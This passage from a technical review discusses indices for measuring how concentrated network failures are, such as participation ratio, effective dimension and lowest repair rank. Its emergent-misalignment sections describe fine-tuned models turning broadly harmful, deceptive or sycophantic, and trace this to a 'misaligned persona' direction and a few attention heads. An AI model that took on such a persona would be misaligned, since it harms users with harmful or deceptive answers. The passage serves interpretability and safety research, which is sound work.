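Another option is to drop every score below a threshold before calculating anything. Hurley and Rickard dislike thresholds because the result depends on where the researcher sets them. For attribution scores, though, a principled choice is the typical size of the error, estimated from a sample of exact measurements.

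### Concentration in real networks

Several studies from 2026 apply such indices to language models, though to the components behind ordinary behaviour and not to failures.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the participation ratio, under the name "effective heads", in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained models to report the value of one of their own neurons, then tested which attention heads carry that value to the place where the model makes its report. They ablated each head in turn and scored it by the drop in the correlation between the reported and true values. The participation ratio doesn't require choosing a k, which was useful because the number of candidate heads depended on the neuron's layer, so a fixed k would have meant something different for each model.

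Tang and colleagues compared values that the model had produced itself with values that the researchers had inserted. The inserted values relied on fewer effective heads when the researchers counted only the heads whose removal hurt, but on more when they used absolute scores. Because the result depends on how negative scores are treated, neither count would have been enough by itself.

Entropy can also measure how evenly the scores are spread across layers. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) used a gradient method to score the connections in four fine-tuned models on tasks such as translation and question answering. They added up the scores in each layer and divided the entropy of the layer totals by its maximum, so that 1 means an even spread. The results ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. The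 changes that fine-tuning made to the models' attention were spread more evenly.

Dividing the entropy by its maximum makes the result depend on the number of layers. Raising the number of layers to the power of the normalised entropy converts it back to an effective number of layers. A normalised entropy of 0.40 corresponds to 2.7 effective layers in a 12-layer model and 4 in a 32-layer model, and 0.74 corresponds to 6.3 and 13 respectively.

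The scores in this study also covered only the 400 highest-ranked connections, so a layer whose connections all ranked lower counts as contributing nothing. To check that those 400 mattered, the team replaced their values with values from a corrupted input, which cut performance by 79 to 86 percent. Doing the same to 400 random connections cut it by 44 to 67 percent. The selected connections are clearly more important than average, but much of the damage comes from corrupting 400 connections, whichever they are.

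Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many attention heads had to be ablated, starting with the most important, to destroy 80 percent of a model's performance on a task. This is a relative of n90 that uses measured damage instead of a sum of scores. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models:

| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
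|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that all models in the family know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The smallest Pythia model could not do the repeated-sequence task in the first place. For factual recall in the smallest Qwen model, Venkatesh gives a count of one in the results table but eight in the text.

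Venkatesh attributes the contrast to the models' attention mechanisms. In Pythia, each head computes its own queries, keys and values, which determine which tokens it attends to and what it copies from them. In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven query heads share one set of keys and values, so ablating one set disables the whole group. One ablation in Qwen can therefore disable as many heads as six or seven ablations in Pythia. The six ablations that Qwen2.5-1.5B needed on repeated sequences could have disabled as many as 36 query heads, more than the 22 that Pythia-1.4B needed. The difference on factual recall is too large for the choice of unit to explain, but Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data.

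A count of one doesn't mean that the head is specific to the task either. In each of the two larger Qwen models, the most important heads for completing names and for recalling facts belong to the same group in the first layer. The model may need that group to work at all. The same could be true of the sets of heads and MLP blocks that Li and Subramani ablated.

The number of ablations needed also depends on the inputs. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 on the 84 facts that every Pythia model got right, but only four on all 357 facts that it got right. The shared facts are easier, and the model's average lead for the right answer was 1.10 on them and 0.65 on the larger set. Venkatesh measured damage by accuracy here, so a wider lead should take more ablations to overcome, just as toy B takes more to fix than toy C. The difference in lead therefore probably explains some of the apparent difference in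 spread.

### Ten failures with ten culprits

An index can also mislead if the researcher averages the scores over many failures before computing it. For example, ten failures might each be due to a single component that scores 5, with a different component responsible each time. In the average, ten components score 0.5 each, as in toy B, so the participation ratio is 10, even though it is 1 for each failure. A researcher who saw only the average might stop looking for a single responsible component, although every failure has one.

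The opposite mistake can happen when the scores have signs. Suppose that one component scores 1 in every failure and that 100 others score 0.1 or −0.1, with signs that vary at random from one failure to the next. Over many failures the small scores average toward zero, and the pooled participation ratio approaches 1. But the participation ratio of the absolute scores in each single failure is 60.5. The layer entropies for the fine-tuned models may have this problem, because Li and colleagues averaged each connection's signed score over a whole dataset before taking the absolute value.

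The remedy is to compute the index for each failure first and then report the median and the range. That still leaves open whether the failures have the same culprits. To find out, a researcher can adapt a procedure that Li and Subramani used on 1,000 examples of each of six ordinary tasks:

1. Score the components on each input separately, and keep the top 10 percent as that input's set.
2. List the components that appear in at least half of these sets.
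3. For each input, calculate what fraction of its set is on the list, and average the results. This average is the reuse.

Applied to failures, reuse separates cases that a pooled index confuses. Here the set for each failure consists of the components with nonzero scores, all of them equal:

| Ten failures | Pooled participation ratio | Participation ratio per failure | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
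| The same single culprit each time | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| A different single culprit each time | 10 | 1 | 0% |
| The same ten culprits each time | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Ten different culprits each time | 100 | 10 | 0% |

Dividing the pooled figure by the per-failure figure gives the number of different patterns of blame, which is 1, 10, 1 and 10 in these four cases. For unequal scores, this works best with entropy. The researcher converts each failure's scores to shares, averages the shares across failures, and divides the exponential of the entropy of the averaged shares by the exponential of the failures' mean entropy. The result ranges from 1, when all failures have identical shares, to the number of failures, when no two have a component in common.

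Whether scores can safely be pooled across examples depends strongly on the unit, because heads and MLP blocks recur far more than neurons do. When Li and Subramani counted only components that appeared in every example, mean reuse for heads and blocks was 38.5 percent. For neurons, it fell below 2 percent once they required a neuron to appear in three quarters of the examples. If failures resemble these tasks, an index computed from pooled neuron scores will mostly reflect how much the failures differ from one another.

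Measured reuse also depends on the cutoff. Keeping the top 30 percent of heads and blocks instead of the top 10 raised the median to 98 percent, partly because larger sets overlap more easily. The scoring method matters even more. Li and Subramani also tried a second method, and its scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with the first method's. The two methods' sets for the same task overlapped less than the first method's sets for two different tasks. Concentration figures from different scoring methods are therefore not directly comparable, even when the index is the same.

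High reuse also doesn't prove that the shared components cause anything. Li and Subramani tested this by ablating the shared set and, for comparison, a random set of the same size with the same mix of heads and blocks. On a Boolean logic task, the models reused many heads and blocks across examples, but ablating these did little more harm than ablating the random ones.

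## Effective dimension: counting directions instead of components

All the measures so far count components. But a failure that involves many components can still be simple if they all write the same vector. Suppose each of toy B's ten pushers adds the same vector to the residual stream when the network fails and nothing when it succeeds. Their attribution scores are equal, so the participation ratio of the scores is 10. Yet the residual stream differs between failing and correct runs along only one direction. Removing that direction cancels all ten pushes and lowers the lead from 2.2 to −2.8, as long as the opposition writes in a perpendicular direction.

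Effective dimension measures how simple a failure is by counting the independent directions that account for most of the difference between failing and correct runs, regardless of how many components contribute to that difference.

### From activation differences to a single number

The calculation needs a collection of failures, because one failure gives only one difference, which always lies along one direction. It has four steps:

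1. Choose a layer and a token position. For each failure, run the network on the failing input and on its matched correct case, and subtract the correct stream from the failing one. This gives a difference vector d for each of the P failures.
2. Subtract the average difference, d̄, from each d, and form the covariance matrix C = (1/P) Σ (d − d̄)(d − d̄)ᵀ. Its entries show how much each pair of coordinates varies together.
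3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of C. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the differences vary without correlation, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction.
4. Summarise the eigenvalues in one number.

The usual summaries are two of the effective numbers from the previous section, calculated from variances λ instead of attribution scores. The participation ratio becomes (Σλ)²/Σλ², and the exponential of the entropy is called the effective rank.

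Suppose the eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1. The participation ratio is 10²/(64 + 1 + 1) = 1.52, and the effective rank is exp(0.639) = 1.9. The differences extend in three directions, but 80 percent of the variance lies along one of them. Using the standard deviations (2.83, 1 and 1) instead of the variances would raise the participation ratio to 2.33.

Neither number measures how many components caused the failures. If the ten pushers wrote mutually perpendicular vectors, but always in the same proportions, every difference would be a multiple of one fixed sum and the failures would look one-dimensional. Conversely, a single MLP block could cause every failure in a class but write in a different direction each time, and the failures would then span many dimensions.

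### Centring, sample size and scale

Step 2, centring, removes whatever all the failures have in common. If toy B's pushers add the same vector in every failure, the centred differences are all zero and the participation ratio is undefined. If the failures also vary in unrelated ways, the ratio can be large. Suppose the failures share a shift with a squared length of 100, and also vary with a variance of 1 in each of 50 other directions. Without centring, the eigenvalues are 100 and fifty 1s, and the participation ratio is 2.2. With centring, the 100 disappears and the ratio is 50.

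*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) defines both versions and mostly uses the centred one, which is standard in neuroscience. The centred version suits research on how brain activity varies from one stimulus to the next. With failures, the shift they share may be the cause, so it makes more sense to start with the uncentred version, which keeps that shift. But a shared shift can also be trivial. If all the failing inputs are longer than their correct cases, part of the shift may just reflect length.

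The number of failures limits the result too. P differences span at most P directions, and one fewer after centring. The earlier study of reworded questions found 11 rewordings that made the model fail, so a centred estimate from them could never exceed 10. Estimates are too low even when they are far from this limit. Under simplifying assumptions, Chun and colleagues derive

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

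where Q is the number of coordinates recorded. If the true dimension is 100 and the stream has 4,096 coordinates, 20 failures give an estimate of about 17, and 200 failures give about 66.

Writing the uncentred ratio in another way shows where the bias comes from:

participation ratio = (Σᵢ |dᵢ|²)² / Σᵢⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

The denominator is large when the differences point the same way. But it also pairs each difference with itself, and these pairs always point the same way. When there are few failures, they make up much of the sum. Chun and colleagues correct for this by using only the terms in which all the inputs are different. On simulated data with a true dimension of 50, their estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. They also measured the activations of Llama 3 on 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the usual formula gave much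 lower dimensions than the corrected one.

Scale affects the participation ratio in two ways. First, long differences dominate it. Ten perpendicular differences of equal length have a participation ratio of 10, but if one is ten times as long as the others, the ratio is 1.2. Dividing each difference by its length prevents this. Second, some directions in the residual stream vary a lot on every input, so unrelated sets of differences can appear to share them. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the stream so that ordinary activations vary equally in all directions.

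### Variance is not causal effect

The eigenvalues depend on how much the activations differ, but the lead depends on what the rest of the network does with those differences. A direction with a variance of 100 may have no effect on the output while one with a variance of 1 decides the answer. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found this kind of mismatch in networks that had learned both easy and hard features of their inputs. The hard features accounted for less of the variance, and much smaller interventions flipped the network's answers about them.

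*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that the top ten directions account for 60 to 70 percent of the variance in a model's misaligned activations, and concludes that the misalignment is low-dimensional. If the figure is 65 percent, the participation ratio could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 24, depending on how evenly that variance is spread across the ten directions. The figure also doesn't show that these directions produce the misaligned behaviour. A direct test would be to remove the top k directions from the activations and find the smallest k that corrects the failure.

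Such a test has to be run well before the output. The lead between two tokens depends on one direction in the final stream, the difference between the vectors that produce their logits. Removing that direction at the last step erases the lead in any failure involving those two tokens, so we can't learn from this how the failure arose.

### The lowest rank that causes or repairs a failure

Researchers can also count directions by changing the weights. A rank-one update adds the product of two vectors, b and a, to a weight matrix W:

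(W + b aᵀ)x = Wx + (a · x) b

A rank-one update to a weight matrix W multiplies a vector b by the dot product of the input x and a vector a, then adds the result to the output. A rank-r update is a sum of r such terms. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model with modest computing resources, freezes W and trains only the added vectors, together called an adapter. To find the lowest repair rank, a researcher trains adapters of increasing rank and reports the rank of the first one that fixes the failure.

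For a single failing input x, the effective dimension is always one, provided that some change in the layer's output would fix the failure. Setting a = x/|x|² adds exactly b to the output, and b can be whatever the repair needs. The measure is therefore informative only for a class of failures, and only if the repair must leave matched correct cases unchanged. When the network confuses the same two tokens in every failure, the same b may work for all of them, and the difficulty is finding one a that separates the failing inputs from the correct ones.

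*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) varied the rank of a safety update to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Rank one was enough to make the model safe while preserving its reasoning, and the paper infers that safety alignment is inherently low-rank. But each adapted matrix in the model's MLP layers had its own pair of vectors, so the update as a whole could write in many directions.

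### A broad failure with a single direction

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of a failure that looks one-dimensional. A model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. There is no single wrong token to score, so another language model rates each whole answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. Researchers typically count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. They use the model before fine-tuning as the correct case.

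In 2025, Turner and colleagues caused this failure with a single rank-one adapter. Soligo and colleagues then looked for a direction in the activations of models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), Soligo's team took the average difference between each misaligned model's activations and those of the model it came from. The paper reports cosines above 0.8 between the resulting directions in all but four layers. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

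Removing one model's layer-24 direction at every layer cut its rate of misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 percent. Removing it at layer 24 alone cut the rate to 4 percent. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data cut their misalignment by 90 and 78 percent.

This is strong evidence that one direction can suppress most of the failure, but weaker evidence that the failure has only one direction, because averaging always produces exactly one. Soligo and colleagues themselves allowed that the representation might have more. Centring would also have removed the average difference, so a centred participation ratio could have missed the most effective direction.

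The direction that the adapter wrote was nearly orthogonal to the direction in the activations that affected the answers, with a cosine of only 0.04. Removing the activation direction from the adapter's update lowered the misalignment rate only from 17 to 13 percent. Presumably later layers turn what the adapter writes into the direction that affects the answers. A failure can therefore have a one-dimensional cause and a nearly one-dimensional effect that lie along different directions.

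Another way to find directions is to use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified the entry that worked best for steering a model towards misalignment. This entry, named the "toxic persona", responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single entries in four other models. With steering, up to 62 percent of an aligned model's answers became misaligned, and misaligned models returned to nearly their original rates of misalignment.

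### Later complications

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, varied the rank of the update directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws and then asked it questions that had nothing to do with code:

| Update | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 1 | 10.4% |
| Adapter of rank 8 | 7.4% |
| Adapter of rank 32 | 5.1% |
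| Adapter of rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights | 0.3% |

By the lowest-rank measure, this failure has a dimension of one. But the failure weakens as the adapter's rank increases, so restricting the rank seems to be part of the cause. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it instead strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already contains. The pattern appeared only in the largest of the three model sizes they tested.

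Training on bad medical advice made about 22 percent of answers misaligned even when Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights. When they kept only the largest R rank-one pieces of that update, misalignment rose steadily with R until it levelled off near the full update's rate. They describe this failure as distributed and high-rank, although Turner and colleagues had shown that a rank-one adapter can produce the same kind of behaviour. An update that causes a failure may therefore have a much higher rank than the failure requires.

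Removing the medical model's own direction at its most important layers cut misalignment from 21.4 to 9.8 percent, while removing a random direction had no such effect. Removing the insecure-code model's direction did not reduce it, so the two failures don't share a single direction. After whitening, the directions for four kinds of harmful training data had cosines of only 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for repeated training runs on the same insecure code. Whitening reduced the cosine between the directions for financial and extreme-sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04, which may explain some of the gap between these results and the cosines above 0.8 that Soligo and colleagues found.

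Misaligned models also differ in how they misbehave. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different mixtures of these behaviours. A direction that lowers the overall rate may therefore reduce some behaviours much more than others.

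The effect of removing a subspace also depends on when it is removed. Nadaf built a four-dimensional subspace from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, by giving it the same text under instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5 percent. Removing Nadaf's subspace also stopped the model from giving bad advice on the topic of its training data, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play a reckless adviser at all. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment. The number of dimensions was a setting of the method, so it is not an estimate of the failure's dimension.

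Training can compensate for an intervention, much as self-repair compensates for an ablation. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a smaller model away from the misaligned direction while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24 to 50 percent. Random steering of the same size did not raise it. They attribute the rise to training pushing harder in the misaligned direction to make up for the steering.

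A quick repair may also work for reasons unrelated to the failure's dimension. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) recreated the rank-one set-up with harmful financial advice and got the same misalignment. Training on safe advice seemed to reverse it within 40 examples, and the model then resisted becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could make the repaired model misaligned again. Earlier work had treated a sharp turn in the adapter's vectors as a sign of the failure, but Rao and colleagues saw this turn only in the first round of harmful training, not in later rounds.

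### From a direction back to components

A direction can also help with the search for components, because it provides something to score when there is no single wrong token. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different kinds of bad advice and found a misaligned direction for each. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the misaligned model into the original and measured how far this turned the stream at layer 23 towards the direction. Out of 368 heads, three were among the top five in all three models. The last two columns show what happened when they replaced five heads' outputs with those of the original model:

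| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five heads therefore account for about three quarters of the misalignment in two of the models and two fifths in the medical one. These figures are rough because the test used only nine prompts and the search did not cover MLP blocks. Still, they show that a failure can be concentrated in fairly few directions and heads. The three shared heads seem to function similarly in each model. Swapping their outputs between models recovered 59 to 119 percent of their effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

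Whether a failure looks compact can depend on the basis, the set of axes used to describe it. Suppose a difference of length 1 lies entirely along one coordinate of a stream with 768 coordinates. If we rotate the axes so that the difference is spread evenly over all of them, each coordinate is about 0.036. The number of coordinates involved rises from 1 to 768, but the eigenvalues don't change, because rotation preserves lengths and angles.

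A network's features are the properties of the input that it represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rotation can make every neuron respond to several features even while the features' directions stay perpendicular. A failure in one feature would then involve many neurons.

Attention heads can divide up a computation in a similar way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied a stricter form of stochastic parameter decomposition to a small language model. The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, trained so that the model's output is preserved even under the most damaging combination of ablations of the unimportant pieces. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads, and many had a recognisable function. The study was about ordinary text, but if one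 of these pieces caused an error, a search over heads would attribute the error to several heads. The model had only four layers and 67 million parameters, so it is unclear how common such pieces are in larger models.

### Interference between features

Some failures may have no faulty part in any basis. A network can represent more features than its stream has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. The cost is interference, in which a reading of one feature picks up part of another. If two features have directions a₁ and a₂ of length 1 and strengths f₁ and f₂, then reading the first gives

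a₁ · (f₁a₁ + f₂a₂) = f₁ + f₂ cos(a₁, a₂)

With a cosine of 0.6, the reading is 0.6 when the second feature has a strength of 1 and the first is absent.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used this idea to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong, without running it on them. They estimate directions for each concept from examples that contain it and calculate

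interference = maxᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where n is the number of directions in the combination. For two directions with a cosine of 0.6, the interference is 0.3. Lu and colleagues first tested this on small models trained to follow commands such as "jump left twice". The models were least accurate on the commands with the most interference, and accuracy rose almost steadily as they added commands with less. Angles also predicted errors in language models that had to combine two facts or recall a fact in another language.

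For the language models, Lu and colleagues first had to subtract the average activation for each type of prompt, because prompt type otherwise dominated the angles. This centring removed background that hid the relevant directions, but centring a set of failures can remove the relevant direction itself.

If interference causes an error, each component may be working exactly as it does on correct inputs, so component blame would find no faulty component. Counting directions can also overstate how distributed the failure is. If 50 different pairs of concepts interfere, each failure may lie along its own direction, and the pooled dimension could be close to 50 even though the same fact about angles explains them all. The correlation between the angles and the errors does not prove that the angles cause the errors. A stronger test would move two overlapping directions apart and check whether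 the error disappears.

### Low dimension as a sign of collapse

A low effective dimension can also mean that the whole network has deteriorated. Oskin trained eight models with the main architecture, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data, and three failed to converge. Activations in the early layers had participation ratios of 98 to 107 in the five successful models and 30 to 46 in the three failed ones, with the lowest in the worst model. The failed models also looked easier to interpret on one of Oskin's measures, which tests how well a neuron's weights reveal the inputs that drive it.

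These ratios describe all the activations, not the differences between failing and correct runs. But a collapsed network also has fewer directions available for its failures. A useful control is to calculate the dimension of the differences between pairs of correct runs, using as many pairs as there are failures. If those differences have a dimension of 30, a dimension of 25 for the failures is unremarkable.

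It also helps to look at the eigenvalues themselves, because a fall in the participation ratio doesn't show whether some directions shrank or one grew. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.52 when the eigenvalues change from 8, 8 and 8 to 8, 1 and 1, and also when they change from 1, 1 and 1 to 8, 1 and 1. Nadaf faced this ambiguity when measuring how steeply a model's loss rises as its weights move in directions associated with misalignment. The participation ratio of the steepness was 3.55, compared with 7.12 for random directions. When both sets were ranked from steepest to flattest, every misalignment direction was steeper than the random direction of the same rank, so the low ratio did not come from directions that had gone flat.

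## How far the measures agree

The toy failures show how differently the measures can treat the same case:

| Toy failure | Smallest fix set | Smallest reproducing set | Participation ratio of removal scores | Participation ratio of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Single source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Even spread, wide margin | 5 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| C. Even spread, narrow margin | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
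| D. Redundant pair | 2 | 1 | undefined | 2 |

Only A gets the same number from every measure. In D, the removal scores are all zero, so they have no participation ratio. Effective dimension isn't in the table because it needs a collection of failures.

### When they have to agree

Suppose the candidates' pushes simply add up. Let S be their total, s the largest push and r the opposition. Removing the largest candidate fixes the failure if S − s is less than r, and keeping it alone reproduces the failure if s is greater than r. Both set sizes are therefore 1 when

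S − s < r < s

This is possible only if the largest candidate supplies more than half of the total push. The participation ratio must then also be low, below 4, because a component with share p adds p² to the sum of squared shares, which keeps the ratio at or below 1/p². The n90 count has no such limit, because hundreds of tiny components may make up the rest of the total.

The measures can disagree even when one component dominates. If one component pushes 4 and the others push a combined 1, both set sizes are 1 when the opposition is between 1 and 4. When the opposition is 4.5, the large component can't reproduce the failure alone, and when it is 0.5, removing that component isn't enough to fix the failure.

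Changing the margin moves the two set sizes in opposite directions. Narrowing it, as from B to C, shrinks the fix set and enlarges the reproducing set. Spreading the failure over more components enlarges both sets. If B had twenty components pushing 0.25 each instead of ten pushing 0.5, the fix set would grow from 5 components to 9 and the reproducing set from 6 to 12.

Redundancy makes removal scores disagree with all the other measures, as D shows. Cancellation can make a distributed failure look concentrated. Suppose B gains two more candidates, one that adds 5 to the wrong answer's lead and one that subtracts 5. The lead is still 2.2, but removing the first fixes the failure, and keeping only that candidate reproduces it. Both set sizes fall to 1, and the participation ratio of the absolute scores falls from 10 to 4.3. If the pair behaves the same way on inputs the network gets right,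 we learn nothing from these changes about why it failed.

Shared directions separate effective dimension from the counts of components, since ten components that write the same vector still occupy only one dimension.

### Sign errors under several measures

Agarwal and colleagues come closest to applying several measures to the same real failures. They graded answers from five models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, to 11,675 problems on 4×4 determinants and 6,470 integrals requiring integration by parts. Language-model judges, with human checks, picked out the wrong answers in which the first wrong value had the right size but the wrong sign. In one such answer, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus before the third term of an expansion, did everything else correctly, and got 323 instead of 83.

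This produced 1,528 sign errors. With 1,725 correct answers for comparison, the study had 3,253 cases. The team replayed each model's own solution up to the token before the sign and took all the measurements there. They used 1,000 cases to choose which layers to test, then fixed their predictions and pass marks in a public record before measuring the other 2,253. Of 29 scored predictions, 23 passed. Four of the six that failed were for Gemma-3-27B, where the layers chosen in advance were not the best ones.

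The team first measured depth by applying the network's final output matrix to the residual stream after every layer. This shows which sign would be ahead if the network stopped there. They counted only cases in which the written sign finished at least 2 logits ahead. The wrong sign's lead usually peaked in the last quarter of the network. Some early peaks were artefacts, such as a leaning towards minus that came from the preceding token and had disappeared by the middle layers. Of the 703 determinant errors counted, 81 peaked before the last quarter. The lead also turned positive before the last quarter and stayed positive in only 26 of those.

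Correct signs mostly appeared late too. In plain subtraction, four of the five models peaked in the last quarter on every problem. Late commitment therefore reflects how these models write signs in general rather than how they fail.

Depth also doesn't measure spread. The lead at each layer is roughly a running total, so if all the layers contributed equally, the lead would peak at the last one and the error would count as perfectly localized. The layers don't contribute equally to the sign errors, because in most models the lead stays close to zero through the middle layers. But the last quarter of Phi-4 contains ten layers, and a late peak doesn't show how many of them matter.

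The table shows depth alongside two interventions, which the next paragraphs explain. The last three columns cover held-out errors, and leads are in logits.

| Model and task | Errors that peak late | Lead lost when five layers are removed | Lead lost when the minus direction is subtracted | Minus signs flipped by the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, determinants | 72% | 1.24 | 5.37 | 17 of 41 (41%) |
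| Mistral-Small-24B, determinants | 95% | 0.32 | 1.00 | 39 of 114 (34%) |
| Phi-4-14B, determinants | 97% | 0.19 | 8.96 | 5 of 122 (4%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, determinants | 94% | 4.25 | 4.52 | 42 of 121 (35%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, determinants | 80% | 2.52 | 8.14 | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Gemma-3-27B, integrals | 70% | 0.91 | 3.96 | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B, integrals | 95% | 0.34 | 6.05 | 39 of 56 (70%) |
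| Phi-4-14B, integrals | 100% | 0.04 | 15.11 | 3 of 68 (4%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, integrals | 97% | 7.09 | 20.72 | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, integrals | 100% | 0.98 | 7.20 | 10 of 25 (40%) |

### Heads, single layers and sets of layers

No single attention head seems to account for the errors. In the held-out tests, ablating one head never lowered the lead by more than 0.45 logits and never changed its sign. The team tested only 5 to 12 heads per model, chosen mainly by direct logit attribution, so they could have missed a head that acts indirectly. In Qwen, switching off all the attention in one important late layer fixed none of 147 errors.

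Direct scores and removal scores disagreed about heads in both directions. One head in Phi-4 had a direct score of 2.89 on determinants, higher than any MLP layer's. Ablating it lowered the lead by 0.46 at first but had no effect when the team repeated the test. In Gemma, a head with a direct score of about zero lowered the lead on integrals by 1.01 when ablated, though the effect shrank to 0.45 on held-out problems. This head presumably acts through later MLP layers.

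Removing one MLP layer also had little effect, except for Llama's last layer, where the drop was 1.79 logits on determinants and 3.46 on integrals. Outside Llama, the largest held-out drop was 0.63 logits. Removing five chosen layers together had a much larger effect on both tasks in Llama and on determinants in Qwen. Each of these three drops was larger than the drop from any of the 40 random five-layer sets tested.

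Agarwal and colleagues take it as a sign of redundancy when layers have small effects alone and large effects together. But contributions that add up, as in toy B, give the same pattern. If contributions add, five layers can't lower the lead by more than the largest single effect plus four times the second largest. In their figures for Llama on determinants, that limit is 1.79 + 4 × 1.39 = 7.35, well above the measured drop of 4.25. Of the ten combinations, only Qwen on determinants exceeds its limit, with a drop of 2.52 against 2.14. Most of these results therefore fit an even spread as well as they fit redundancy.

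The paper is also slightly unclear about what "removing" a layer meant. It describes this in one place as replacing the layer's output with its average, and in another as deleting only the part of the output that favours a minus. The first seems more likely, because a separate test that deleted only that part from Llama's last layer lowered the lead by 0.86 instead of 1.79.

Phi-4 is harder to explain. Its errors look the most localized by depth, but removing the layers supposedly responsible has less effect than removing layers at random. Fifteen of its late MLP layers contribute to the sign on determinants, and the two singled out supply just 19 percent of the MLP layers' positive contribution. Replacing the outputs of all fifteen with averages lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits, when the median lead was 17.8. On held-out errors, removing the five chosen layers lowered the lead by 0.19,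 while removing five random layers lowered it by 2.70 on average.

Self-repair is one possible reason. Another is that the averages may also make a minus more likely. Most of Phi-4's errors are wrongly written minus signs, and if the fifteen layers tend to make a minus more likely on any input, replacing their outputs with averages leaves much of that effect in place. Subtracting the minus direction from one of these layers at triple strength lowered the lead by 3.08, more than twice as much as averaging all fifteen, which gives this explanation some support. Replacing the layers' outputs with values from correct answers that contain a plus would be a better test.

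The paper also infers that the smallest set of layers that would fix a typical Phi-4 error has more than fifteen members. This doesn't follow, because the team removed layers in order of their direct scores without searching for other combinations, and the random sets suggest that this order is a poor guide.

### The same edit, scored in two ways

To get the minus direction, the team took the vector in the network's final matrix that produces the logit for a minus, subtracted the vector that produces the logit for a plus, and adjusted for the final rescaling. At two late layers, they measured how far each layer's output pointed along this direction and subtracted three times that amount, so that the output pointed twice as far the other way.

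Steering flips 4 percent of Phi-4's wrong minus signs on each task, making it by far the least steerable model by this measure. Agarwal and colleagues predicted this before the held-out test, and it is their main evidence that knowing where a model makes a decision doesn't tell us whether we can change it there.

But the edit lowered Phi-4's lead on determinants by 8.96 logits, more than in any other model. The signs stayed the same because the leads were so large before the edit. On the discovery cases, the edit roughly halved Phi-4's lead whatever its size, and flipped only the two errors with the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75. Mistral-Small's lead on determinants fell by only 1.00 logit, but a third of its signs flipped because its typical lead was between 0.5 and 3.

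Scoring the same edit by the lead lost and by the share flipped gives very different rankings, with a rank correlation of −0.14 across the ten rows of the table. On this evidence, the main difference between Phi-4 and the other models is the same as the one between toys B and C. A strong enough edit can repair some of Phi-4's errors even at a single layer. At twelve times the normal strength instead of three, subtracting the direction at one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and subtracting it at another flipped 29 of 40 integral errors.

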